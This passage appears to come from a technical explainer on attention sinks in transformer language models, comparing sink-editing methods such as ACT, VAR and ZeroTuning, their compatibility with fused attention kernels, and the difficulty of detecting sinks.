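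Reducing attention to a sink is riskier when the model can't attend to another one. Most layers of Gemma-4 can attend only to recent tokens, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the question was too far from the text sink to attend to it. Image tokens acted as sinks instead, but their value vectors were of ordinary size and dominated the attention output. The key edit barely reduced these sinks, yet it changed Gemma-4-12B's predictions more than a hundred times as much as those of the four full-attention models. A delimiter could act like these image tokens in a long text if it were the only sink left inside the window, so it would be safer to check those layers before applying ACT to such a model.

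Protecting a sink's precision does not create this conflict. A rounding error in its key changes its score for every later query, and an error in its value is multiplied by a large attention weight in the output. Both errors are worth avoiding even if the program then reduces that weight in some heads.

### The cost of editing attention weights

Like ACT, VAR changes attention weights after softmax, so it can't use FlashAttention, a fused kernel that computes scores, softmax and output together in small blocks. Both methods must use ordinary attention instead, which needs far more memory for long prompts.

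ZeroTuning can avoid this, because multiplying a weight by $\gamma$ and renormalizing is the same as adding $\ln\gamma$ to the raw score before softmax. A kernel that accepts such an addition gives the exact result. For other kernels, Han and colleagues multiply the first token's key by $\gamma$, which multiplies its raw score instead and changes the weight much more abruptly. In the earlier example, where one key scores 7 and 999 score 0, the first key has 52% of the attention. Multiplying its weight by 1.5 and renormalizing raises this to 62%, but multiplying its key by 1.5 raises it to 97%. If the raw score is negative, scaling up the key lowers the weight. In their tests, accuracy followed similar trends with both versions for moderate factors, but fell sharply with the key version when the factor was too large or too small.

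Zhang and colleagues also edit the keys, so an unmodified fused kernel can run afterward. They report negligible extra computation.

ACT's central step could probably run with a fused kernel too, because it keeps the ratios among ordinary tokens. Its output for one query is

$$o' = A_{\text{BOS}}\,v_{\text{BOS}} + \beta\sum_{s\in S'}A_s v_s + \Big(O + (1-\beta)\sum_{s\in S'}A_s\Big)\bar v$$

where BOS is a sink, $S'$ contains the later sinks, $O$ is the total attention on ordinary tokens and $\bar v$ is their weighted average value vector. A program needs only the kernel's normal output, its softmax denominator, and separate scores for the few sinks. It can subtract the sinks' contributions from the normal output to find $\bar v$, and then recombine the parts. This becomes numerically delicate when $O$ is close to zero.

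Finding the sinks is the harder part, since ACT's threshold needs attention averaged over all queries. Tests based on hidden states or key directions avoid this averaging, but they could miss the milder sinks that ACT also lowers. Su and colleagues also call fast, accurate detection of sinks whose positions change with the input an open problem, both for methods that lower sinks and for methods that preserve them.
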